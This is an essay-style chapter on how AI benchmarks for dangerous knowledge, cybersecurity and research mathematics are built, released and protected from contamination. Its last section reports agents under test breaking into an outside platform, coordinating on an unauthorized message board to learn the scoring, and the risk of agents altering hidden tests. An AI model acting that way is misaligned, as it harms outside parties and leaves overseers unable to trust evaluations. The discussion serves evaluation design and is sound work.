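Benchmarks about viruses or cyberattacks can do harm more directly than benchmarks in mathematics, which can do harm only through what AI developers do with them. Someone planning an attack could learn from the questions and worked solutions. A model that gets better at answering the questions may also get better at helping that person, even if the improvement doesn't bring the next generation of AI any closer.

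Memorized answers also matter more in these benchmarks. A model that has memorized how to fix a failed virology experiment can give the fix to any user with the same problem, so contamination spoils the test and may also make the model more dangerous.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "information hazard", distinguished data hazards from attention hazards. A data hazard is a set of specific details that are dangerous, such as instructions, while an attention hazard comes from pointing people toward something already known. A benchmark can be both, because its answer key contains details and its choice of topics shows what specialists consider dangerous.

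### Two biology tests, released in opposite ways

People from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, helped make two well-known tests of dangerous knowledge. They published one in full and restricted access to the other.

The public benchmark is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which had cost more than $200,000 to develop. They later cut the set to 3,668. Academics and technical consultants started from the steps an attacker would have to take, then wrote questions about knowledge that comes just before the dangerous knowledge, is close to it or forms one component of it. They left out some areas of biology because they did not think a public benchmark could safely list them.

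At least two experts from different organizations checked each question for quality. The makers also dropped every question that any specialist flagged as sensitive. Two more experts judged each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the whole set against American export controls. The makers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, about one for every 12 they kept.

The researchers then used the 122 withheld questions to check whether the public ones were a good proxy for them. Two models answered about the same share of each set correctly, both before and after the researchers tried to remove the dangerous knowledge. That's only two models, but it suggests that a tester can estimate how well a model answers questions about the most dangerous material without publishing any of it.

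The restricted benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. (AI Frontiers counted 57 writers, perhaps because some people's questions were cut.) The contributors had almost six years of research experience on average, and SecureBio found many of them at a virology conference because the project was hard to explain in a cold email. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio dropped questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, and left out a little material it judged too hazardous.

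| | WMDP | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Size at release | 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them on biology | 322 questions, 221 of them with an image |
| What it tests | Facts, many of them from published papers | Working out why an experiment went wrong |
| Expert score | None reported | 22.1% |
| Model scores at release | GPT-4: 82% on biology, 52% on cybersecurity, 60% on chemistry | o3: 43.8%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 37.6% |
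| Who can use it | Anyone | Mainly developers and researchers testing models |

The difference in access makes sense given what each test contains. Many WMDP questions came from open-access papers, so publishing them gave an attacker little that wasn't already available in a library. The virology questions had to be ones that a web search couldn't answer. This makes them a better test of expertise but also riskier to release, because publishing the answers would add to what a stranger can find online.

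The experts' 22.1 percent looks alarmingly low for questions in their own specialties, but the scoring was severe. Each question offered between four and ten statements, and the answer counted only if the expert picked out every true one and no false ones. Suppose every question had five statements and an expert judged each correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. Then

score = *q*⁵.

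A score of 22 percent corresponds to a *q* of 74 percent, and o3's 43.8 percent to a *q* of 85 percent. On this rough model, o3 was only somewhat better than the virologists at judging individual statements, even though its score was about twice theirs. SecureBio also points out that the answer key records a consensus of several virologists, and suspects that models do well because they learned that consensus from their training data. The test doesn't measure danger directly, because it covers only standard techniques that researchers use every day.

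GPT-4 scored 82 percent on the biology part of WMDP when the benchmark came out, which left little room to measure improvement in better models. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) call WMDP an important step, but mainly a proxy for knowledge rather than a test of what a model can do. Researchers now use WMDP mainly to study how to remove knowledge from models.

Developers now use the virology test in their risk assessments, including those for models that anyone can download. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) finds that an open coding model from Meta scores roughly as well as the human experts, and no higher than other open models. Attackers can therefore download models that answer the questions about as well as a virologist, even though the test's makers have kept the questions themselves from them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives the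 number of questions as 279, reports that the company Reflection also ran the test on its first open model.

### Removing what the test finds

A developer can use such a test to reduce the danger as well as measure it. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model still has the knowledge, and a cleverly worded prompt may get it out. Li and colleagues wanted to remove the knowledge itself, an approach called unlearning, and needed a public test of whether a method worked.

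Their own method, CUT, changes how a model represents a topic internally. They began by recording the model's internal activity after telling it that it was a novice in a dangerous subject, and again after telling it that it was an expert. The difference between the two, *h*, is a direction that roughly corresponds to knowing less. They then trained the model to minimize

loss = ‖*M*(*x*) − (*M*₀(*x*) + *c* *h*)‖² + *α* ‖*M*(*y*) − *M*₀(*y*)‖²

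where *M*₀ is the original model's internal activity and *M* is the new model's, *x* is text about the dangerous subject and *y* is ordinary text from Wikipedia. The first term pushes the model toward the novice state when it reads dangerous material. The second keeps its behavior on everything else close to what it was. The constants *c* and *α* set how hard to push and how much weight to give to keeping other knowledge.

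The table shows the percentage of questions that two open models answered correctly before and after. Guessing would score 25 percent.

| Questions | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MMLU, college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
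| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU, computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

The method worked on its target and left most other subjects nearly intact, but it destroyed the models' ordinary knowledge of virology. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, so a medical student could no longer use the models to learn the basics. In computer security, the loss would hurt defenders, who need much the same knowledge as attackers. Li and colleagues propose giving the original model to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, and the reduced one to everyone else. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they weren't sure the benefit would be worth the damage.

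The evidence that the models had lost the knowledge is mixed. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could recover the answers only slightly better than chance. An automated attack that broke through Yi's ordinary refusals in under 50 steps got only gibberish from the reduced model after 2,500 steps, although the researchers tried it on just one question from each subject. But when they trained a reduced model further on cybersecurity text, its score recovered. Anyone who can download a model can do this, so the method suits companies that keep their models on their own servers and control what customers can do to them. It offers little protection for open models like Meta's and Reflection's.

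Another weakness is that the biology texts used to remove knowledge from the model included the papers on which WMDP's questions were based. The researchers didn't train on the questions themselves, but those questions were closer to the training material than a real attacker's might be.

For someone deciding whether to write questions, WMDP is still the best example of a dangerous-knowledge benchmark whose usefulness doesn't depend on a government or a company's goodwill. Any researcher could download it and try to build a better method, which would have been much harder with a test as restricted as the virology one.

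### What novices could do with AI

Benchmark scores measure what a model does alone, whereas an attacker would be a person using a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) compared biology novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI or SecureBio. The study's eight sets of tasks included the Virology Capabilities Test and Humanity's Last Exam.

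Of the 57 participants, ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI so that each served as their own control. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. They worked on long tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks, and those with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers.

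On the virology test, novices scored 5.1 percent with only the internet and 27.7 percent with AI, compared with 22 percent for experts. On a companion test about pathogens that worry biosecurity specialists, novices scored 10.4 percent without AI and 41.3 percent with it, compared with 31.0 percent for experts. Experts outscored novices with AI on a molecular biology test, 32.5 percent to 25.3 percent. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the results show how much AI can help a patient amateur, but they don't show that amateurs with AI outperform virologists with AI.

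In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy after statistical adjustment rose from about 5 percent without AI to a little over 17 percent with it, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe novices as 4.16 times as accurate with AI, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. Its 95 percent interval runs from 2.6 to 6.9, well above 1, so the effect is clearly real.

Models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent, almost twice the score of novices with AI. The novices clearly did best on Humanity's Last Exam, where they scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. The researchers attribute this result to the interaction between person and model. A simpler explanation is that a few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop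 using it early. They report no such problem with the virology test, which is a practical advantage of restricting access to its questions.

In the study, 89.6 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure comes from an AI analysis of what participants wrote, and those who didn't mention a refusal may not have asked for anything a model would refuse. It is weak evidence that the safeguards failed in nine cases out of ten, but it does suggest that they rarely hindered participants who asked this kind of question.

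All the tasks were done on a computer. In Active Site's trial, models from the same period had not helped novices at the laboratory bench. A novice who passes a test by consulting a chatbot could therefore probably do less with a real virus than the score suggests.

Zhang and colleagues accept that their result is an attention hazard, because people with little training would learn from it that AI could make up for some of the training they lack. They published it anyway, arguing that hiding it would leave governments and developers unaware of how fast the risk is changing and would delay better safeguards. But they released only totals and left out any detail that someone could follow.

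This is a substantive argument because it compares the harm from publishing with the harm from silence, but it includes no estimate of either. Both were probably modest, because SecureBio's results had already been public for months and anyone with a chatbot could discover that it answers biology questions. An attacker would gain little from knowing the average score of ten humanities graduates, and the new information was mostly useful to people responsible for safeguards.

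### Two release statements in cybersecurity

Safe and dangerous knowledge are harder to separate in cybersecurity than in biology. To fix a flaw, a defender often has to show that it can be exploited, and a company may advertise a model's skill at exploiting flaws while worrying about its misuse. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 came with statements about the risk of releasing them.

CyberDualEval, from November, measures whether models help with legitimate security work and refuse the rest. Its 430 tasks are built on known vulnerabilities, and each has three stages: explaining the flaw, demonstrating it, and turning it into a working attack. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts rate, on a scale from 1 to 4, how much work an attacker would still have to do after a successful demonstration. Pairs of experts gave the same rating only 52.5 percent of the time, though they agreed on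 whether the risk was lower or higher 82.4 percent of the time. This disagreement is a good reason for WMDP's rule of dropping a question when anyone objects.

Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a demonstration or an attack, including the 157 lower-risk demonstrations, and some also refused requests to explain a flaw. The three open models almost never refused, and they succeeded on 59 to 64 percent of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check.

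In their ethics statement, Saebo and colleagues write that attackers could use the benchmark to study models' limits, test ways around safeguards, or practice, but they call this unlikely without explaining why. A few paragraphs earlier, they recommend the benchmark to other researchers for developing new ways around safeguards, so they expect well-meaning people to use it for at least one of those purposes. As precautions, they release no model, and they release the benchmark and code only for lawful, authorized research, with a license and warnings.

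They could have done better, because they had run an experiment on almost the same question. They gave two models a working demonstration of a flaw and measured how much more often the models then built an attack. With the highest-rated demonstrations, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27, and the other's rose from 21 to 26. For flaws with the lowest-rated demonstrations, neither model succeeded with or without the demonstration. The researchers could have applied the same test to their release by asking how much each part would help an attacker.

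The tasks themselves probably do little to speed up AI, because most come from public collections of vulnerabilities and many of the attacks are also public. The programs that check whether an attack has worked could do more. The researchers note that these programs are expensive to build, and a developer could use them to provide verifiable rewards in training, since open models already succeed on many of the tasks but not all. The ethics statement doesn't mention training.

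*KaliBench*, from October (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026), openly offers material for training AI models as well as testing them. It tests whether a model can turn a plain-English request into the right command for Kali Linux, an operating system that security professionals use for its large collection of security tools. An AI model wrote 27,700 questions from the tools' public manuals, and the researchers filtered them down to 8,504. They set aside 5,000 for testing and released the other 3,504 for training, together with a reward function that compares a model's command with the answer key without running the command.

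The training, done on a single graphics processor, raised a small security model's share of exactly correct commands from 19.7 to 32.2 percent when it had to choose the tool itself. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model more than 80 times its size, scored 33.0 percent. The gains were smaller when the small model could read the manuals, with one version that combined two kinds of training improving by only about two points.

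KaliBench argues in its ethics statement that the benchmark introduces no new security threat, because its material comes from public manuals, covers single commands rather than whole attacks, and reveals no new technique. These reasons hold for the questions, but the statement leaves out the training gains, which the paper elsewhere presents as one of its main contributions. A small model that handles these tools almost as well as a huge one could run on an attacker's own computer, where no company could monitor its use. The license forbids commercial use, which restricts security firms that want to train defensive tools, but criminals can ignore it.

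Neither team adequately weighs the risk in its statement. That would require comparing what an attacker gains from the release with what the attacker already has, and asking whether releasing less would keep most of the benefit. Li, Suryanto and colleagues make only the comparison, and they make it for their questions but not for their training set. Saebo and colleagues mostly assert that misuse is unlikely.

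Releasing KaliBench was probably still reasonable. Attackers who want a capable model can already download one that scores higher, and withholding the training set would achieve little because the manuals and the method are public. But an ethics statement doesn't prove that someone has thought the question through. An expert asked to contribute to a similar project would learn more by asking whether the release will include a checking program or a training set, and whether anyone has estimated what those would add.

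### Secrecy and outside checking

Li, Pan and colleagues published WMDP partly because they objected to how companies tested for dangerous knowledge. Companies mostly used private tests that covered a few specific scenarios. Other researchers could not study these tests, and a low score was weak evidence that a model could not be misused in other ways.

Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge creates a problem that ordinary benchmarks don't have. A developer wants a high score on an ordinary benchmark but may want a low one on this kind of test. It could use the public questions to train a model to fail them while leaving the rest of the model's dangerous knowledge intact. The 122 withheld questions offer some protection, because a model that had lost only the public answers would still do well on them. For this to work, someone independent would have to hold those questions and run them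 on each new model.

Keeping the questions secret makes errors harder to catch. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and acknowledged that it is becoming difficult to tell who is right. Outside virologists can't help settle these cases without seeing the questions. Nothing suggests that the virology test has as many errors as FrontierMath had, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model would want more than the test makers' assurance that the answers are correct. Errors in the answer key could make a dangerous model score too low or a harmless one score too high.

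One compromise is to share a test privately among developers and government institutes. Scores would then be comparable across developers because every model would answer the same questions, and officials could rerun the test instead of relying on a company's report. But each additional organization that holds the questions could leak them. If ten organizations each had a 3 percent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26 percent, and a leak cannot be undone. Private sharing also leaves out academics, who are the most likely to publish an unwelcome finding about the test.

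The makers of a benchmark could also publish a small sample. With about twenty of the least dangerous questions, a virologist could judge whether the test resembles real laboratory work, and a prospective contributor could see what the makers want. This sample couldn't show how many of the other answers are wrong, because the makers would have chosen it for safety rather than at random. To estimate the error rate, outside experts would need to see a random selection in confidence. If they found three faulty answers among 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent. They would have to check a few hundred to get a useful estimate, and the virology test has only about 300, so they might as well check them all.

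The best arrangement would probably combine the two biology tests' approaches. The makers would publish questions about knowledge that is already easy to find, so that anyone could work on removing it from models. They would keep private the practical questions whose answers can't be found by searching, have a few outside specialists with no stake in the result check every answer, and publish the specialists' conclusions. This would cost more than either approach alone. The specialists would also have to be trustworthy enough to see the answers, and in virology such people are often the ones the makers need as contributors.

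## How designers keep problems out of training, and what it costs

Few people were allowed to see the virology test. A benchmark maker who wants others to use the problems needs different protections, and the easiest ones mainly guard against accidental use in training.

### Five protections

A marker phrase, often called a canary string, is a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in every file. The code appears nowhere else, so a developer can search its training data for it and delete the files that contain it. Outsiders can also test a model by giving it the first few characters of the code. If the model can complete the rest, its training data almost certainly included a file containing the code. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks released in 2022, has a marker phrase, but OpenAI still found parts of the benchmark in GPT-4's training data, according to its technical report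 on the model, and left BIG-bench out of its published results.

A marker protects only the files that still contain it. Someone who pastes a question into a blog post or translates it will usually omit the marker. A dishonest developer could search for the marker to find the benchmark. And a developer that filters its training data perfectly can still download the problems and use them to measure progress while developing a model.

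A license can forbid both uses, but it works best on companies that are cautious about legal risk. The makers can't act on a violation until they discover it, and developers rarely publish their training data or internal test results. Copyright also protects only the wording of a problem, not the mathematics in it, so a developer could have a model rewrite each problem and train on the new version.

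Makers can instead keep the problems private and run the tests themselves, as Epoch does with the held-out part of FrontierMath. A developer that can't see the answers and can't run tests on demand can't easily train on the problems or use them to compare designs. Privacy also keeps dangerous details from attackers. But the leading models run on their developers' computers, so a tester has to send a company the questions to test its model, and each test could leak them.

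Some services address this by promising zero data retention, meaning they process a question without storing it. The tester has to trust the promise, and companies don't offer these terms for every model. The terms can also change the test. Gilbert, a mathematician who contributed to First Proof, reports in *First Proof, Second Proof* that models used this way made up references because they could not search the web, but that their proofs seemed more likely to be correct without web search.

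The last protection is to use each problem once and then replace it, as the AIMO competition does. A model trained on the old problems can't have memorized the next set. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes RealMath, a benchmark that automatically takes new problems from mathematics papers posted after a model's training data ends. This takes little work, but it works only for theorems with a short numerical or symbolic answer, which favors fields such as probability and statistics. A model with web access might also find the source paper.

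| Protection | Uses it can prevent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Marker phrase | Accidental training | Copies lose the marker, and developers can ignore it |
| License | Training and comparing designs, if the developer obeys | Violations are hard to detect |
| Private problems | Training, comparing designs and misuse by attackers | Testing reveals the questions, and outsiders can't check the answers |
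| Zero data retention | Training on questions sent during a test | It rests on a promise and isn't available for every model |
| Replacement | Inflated scores and repeated use of the same test | Used problems become training material, and new ones take work |

None of these measures stops a company from advertising a good score. Private or fresh problems may even help it do so, because investors have more reason to believe a score on problems the model can't have memorized.

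### Scoring 26 benchmarks on how well they last

Most makers of well-known benchmarks have chosen weak protections. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) used their BenchRisk system to score how safely someone could rely on each of 26 benchmarks when making a decision, such as whether to deploy a model. From the benchmarks' public documentation, they compiled 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 measures that makers can take to prevent this. They grouped the failures under five qualities, including longevity, or staying informative over time.

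Each failure starts with a severity *s* between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1, which assumes the worst. Each measure then removes a fraction of the severity, the likelihood or both. If *s*′ and *l*′ are what remain, the benchmark earns

points = *s* − *s*′ × *l*′.

One failure on the list, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like, which they need to do to use it as a development metric. Refusing to run tests on demand cuts the likelihood of this failure by 70 percent, to 0.3, and is worth 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points. A second measure that halved the remaining likelihood would raise the total to 0.68. The researchers add up the points for each quality and rescale them so that 100 means the benchmark's makers have dealt with every known risk.

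The median score for longevity was 5.5, while the medians for the other four qualities were between 42 and 61. Six benchmarks scored zero on longevity. Humanity's Last Exam scored 11, although its makers keep some questions private. GPQA scored 5. Its makers added a marker phrase and put the questions in a password-protected archive, but they published the password.

Only two benchmarks scored above 30. AILuminate, a safety test for businesses choosing a model, scored 75, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, scored 52. The public version of ARC-AGI scored 9. The two versions were within seven points of each other on each of the other four qualities, so nearly all of the difference between them came from secrecy and the restrictions that go with it.

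These numbers depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. When five of them separately scored a benchmark on social bias, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 measures. At least one of the researchers had worked on AILuminate, which came first.

The longevity score also measures the precautions designers took, not how long a benchmark stayed useful. McGregor and colleagues tried to compare it with how quickly models had improved on seven of the benchmarks. Scores on the private ARC-AGI puzzles rose more slowly than scores on the others between 2019 and mid-2024, but seven benchmarks were too few for a conclusion. Models have since caught up with the original ARC-AGI puzzles, so secrecy can help keep scores accurate without keeping a benchmark difficult.

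### Why academics publish their problems

McGregor and colleagues attribute the low longevity scores mostly to the benchmark makers' goals rather than to carelessness. Most of the benchmarks came from academics, whose field expects them to publish their data so that others can repeat the work. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, strongly encourages this for papers on benchmarks. BetterBench, another system for rating benchmarks, gives credit for making the test data accessible, so releasing the data can raise a benchmark's BetterBench score while lowering its BenchRisk score.

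Academics customarily publish benchmark problems for good reasons. Researchers can compare two methods fairly only if they test both on the same problems, and outsiders can check published answers, as FutureHouse did with Humanity's Last Exam. When the problems are public, developers can also see which ones a model gets wrong, and therefore what they might change in its design or training.

McGregor and colleagues accept the premise of Steiner's objection to benchmarks. They write that a benchmark researchers can download may advance AI capabilities faster than a private one. They see this as a benefit that makers lose by keeping a benchmark private, so they recommend privacy only for benchmarks that people use to make real decisions. Someone worried about acceleration would see the same effect as a reason for privacy.

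### First Proof's first ten problems

First Proof keeps the answers secret until the test is over and then publishes everything.

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research, which they had answered but not published. Most were lemmas, small results proved on the way to a larger one, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. To commit to their answers without revealing them, the mathematicians also posted encrypted proofs, then released the key about a week later. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* describes the challenge as a response to companies that announced mathematical results without showing how they got them.

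The questions took little extra work to invent because their authors needed the answers for their own papers. They are less suitable for reinforcement learning than FrontierMath's problems because, as Abouzaid and colleagues note, an expert has to grade the proofs.

The mathematicians exposed some questions to AI companies even before the release, by testing about 20 candidates on models from Google and OpenAI. They first switched off the setting that lets the companies train on users' conversations, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30, and both companies' terms allowed longer storage in some cases.

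In these private tests, the public models solved two of the ten problems. After the questions were made public, OpenAI's internal model appeared to solve five and a Google system six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Amateurs and academics who linked several public models together solved three.

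Nobody outside the companies could tell how much of their advantage came from better models and how much from human help. In an account quoted in the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, OpenAI says it ran the problems with limited human supervision on "versions of the model along training" and sometimes suggested which strategies to retry. This shows that a developer can try new problems on an unfinished model within days, even while the answers are still secret, though it doesn't show that OpenAI used the results to choose between versions.

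### The second batch

For the next round, in June, the organizers ran every test themselves. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that they turned down offers to test the companies' most advanced internal models because they wanted to inform mathematicians about systems anyone could use. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the full process.

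Contributors had to supply a problem with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, they also wrote a statement about what was new in the argument and how hard it had been to find. One pair had worked on their problem for four to five months, and another contributor's team had needed a few hours. Everyone agreed not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September, and not to discuss the problem with any AI system except under zero data retention.

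The contributors tested their problems on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on those terms, with a 30-minute limit. The organizers dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from published work, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. Humanity's Last Exam filtered its problems in a similar way, but here a specialist also refereed each human proof before the test, which guards against wrong answer keys.

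The organizers left OpenAI's strongest public model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, out of these trials because it was not available with zero data retention. Three of the four systems in the final runs relied on that model, so OpenAI's computers must have received the problems. The organizers describe no zero data retention terms for those runs, but this mattered little because they published the problems nine days after the runs ended. Zero data retention is much more valuable for a benchmark whose makers want to reuse its problems.

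Three of the systems were harnesses, programs that call one or more AI models repeatedly and have them check and revise their work. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists then met at Harvard to grade 39 proofs without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees read each proof, and the organizers counted it as basically right if it needed at most minor revisions.

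| System | Developer | Basically right, out of 10 | Cost | Cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | Princeton | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of errors on OpenAI's servers, and the organizers thought it would plausibly have solved it. Technical faults may also have lowered Momus's score. Some grades were borderline, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the best result at six or seven problems. ProofCouncil spent $951 on a geometry problem that no system solved.

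The referees' comments are more informative than the totals. ProofCouncil solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that gave a stronger intermediate result than the human proof. Richard Schwartz contributed a problem about Möbius bands, changing the setting so that a model couldn't simply apply the published theorem. Three systems adapted his published proof, and two of them did not cite it. Keeping an answer off the internet prevents a model from memorizing it, but a model can still borrow from similar proofs, as mathematicians do.

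On another geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem almost identical to the statement it was supposed to prove and attributed the theorem to a real paper. A grader without specialist knowledge could easily have missed this. If all 30 referees worked for both days of the meeting, each AI proof took about a day and a half of expert time.

### Money for the test and its contributors

The first batch had no funding. The second had support from academic institutes and foundations, and donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. The organizers had asked for donations from companies whose systems they were considering testing, which is a conflict of interest. They accepted only unconditional donations and did not pay themselves from the money. The graders didn't know whose proofs they were reading, and anyone can check the published record for favoritism. These are better safeguards than FrontierMath's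 contributors had, although a foundation that needs money for its next round still has some reason to keep donors happy.

The referees received modest research funding, but the organizers' report doesn't mention any fee for the problem writers. Gilbert describes a long discussion about ethics at the contributors' workshop, including whether contributors should be paid. Mathematicians tend to treat problems as belonging to the community and share them for no more than travel and food. A business would pay for the problems, and Gilbert considered the data "incredibly valuable".

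Money was probably not the main obstacle. At FrontierMath's rates, ten problems would cost $3,000 to $10,000, compared with $9,116 in computing charges for the second batch. Paying would also be fairer to mathematicians who can't afford to give up consulting for seven months. But if the fees came from AI companies' donations, contributors who wanted to stay independent of those companies would in effect be taking their money. Working for free avoids that, though the companies then get the problems without paying for them once the test is over.

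AI developers gain fairly little from First Proof. Most of the proofs were going to appear in research papers anyway, so it mainly changed when developers could see them. The referee reports add more, because they explain where dozens of AI proofs went wrong, and a developer could use them to improve an automatic grader of proofs. Still, ten problems and 39 graded answers are very little compared with what developers buy from suppliers such as Mercor.

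### The price of starting again

Replacing the problems after every round makes it hard to measure progress. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems in October's third batch and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Each solved two more than in the second batch, counting ProofCouncil's earlier score as seven. The charges fell to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that both systems had switched to newer models, which probably explains much of the gain. But the problems were also different, and the maximum length of the human proofs had risen to 12 pages. Chance also matters with so few problems. A system with a 70 percent chance of solving each problem would solve at least nine of ten about 15 percent of the time.

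More problems would help, but they would require many more mathematicians. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician comes up with a few suitable questions a year. If each supplied three, a new set as large as FrontierMath's original 300 would take all the suitable questions that 100 mathematicians come up with in a year. Grading four systems on all 300 would take about 1,800 days of expert time at the second batch's rate.

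Problems can also become too easy before anyone uses them. In the spring, the models were struggling with one step of Gilbert's problem. By the time of the test, OpenAI had announced so many results in combinatorics that Gilbert expected its models to manage that step easily, and the problem went into a separate public set. First Proof plans its fourth batch for January 2027, and after a score of nine out of ten, the organizers will need harder problems as well as new ones.

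### Keeping answers from the model being tested

All five protections are aimed mainly at people and companies. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

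An agent willing to break into another company's computers to learn about the scoring might also take an answer key if it found one. Testers therefore have to protect the key from the model as well as from its developer. In BenchRisk, published the year before, McGregor and colleagues adapted a US government procedure for information security. They changed the word "threats" to "failure modes" to avoid presuming that anyone was attacking the benchmark. For tests of capable agents, it now seems reasonable to presume that someone or something is.

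For First Proof's second batch, the organizers gave each system a new cloud computer, shut it down after the run, and had people grade the proofs several days later, so the agents had no scoring program to find or tamper with. But the systems needed internet access to call the models and download papers, and the human proofs were presumably stored on their authors' computers, where an agent might have been able to reach them. Organizers could reduce this risk by keeping the proofs encrypted or offline until every run has ended.

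Coding benchmarks are harder to protect, because a program has to run hidden tests on the agent's work. The agent may be able to read or change those tests if they are on the computer it is using. A tester can copy the finished work to a separate machine and run the tests there, but this takes longer, and the agent can't use the hidden tests to correct its mistakes.
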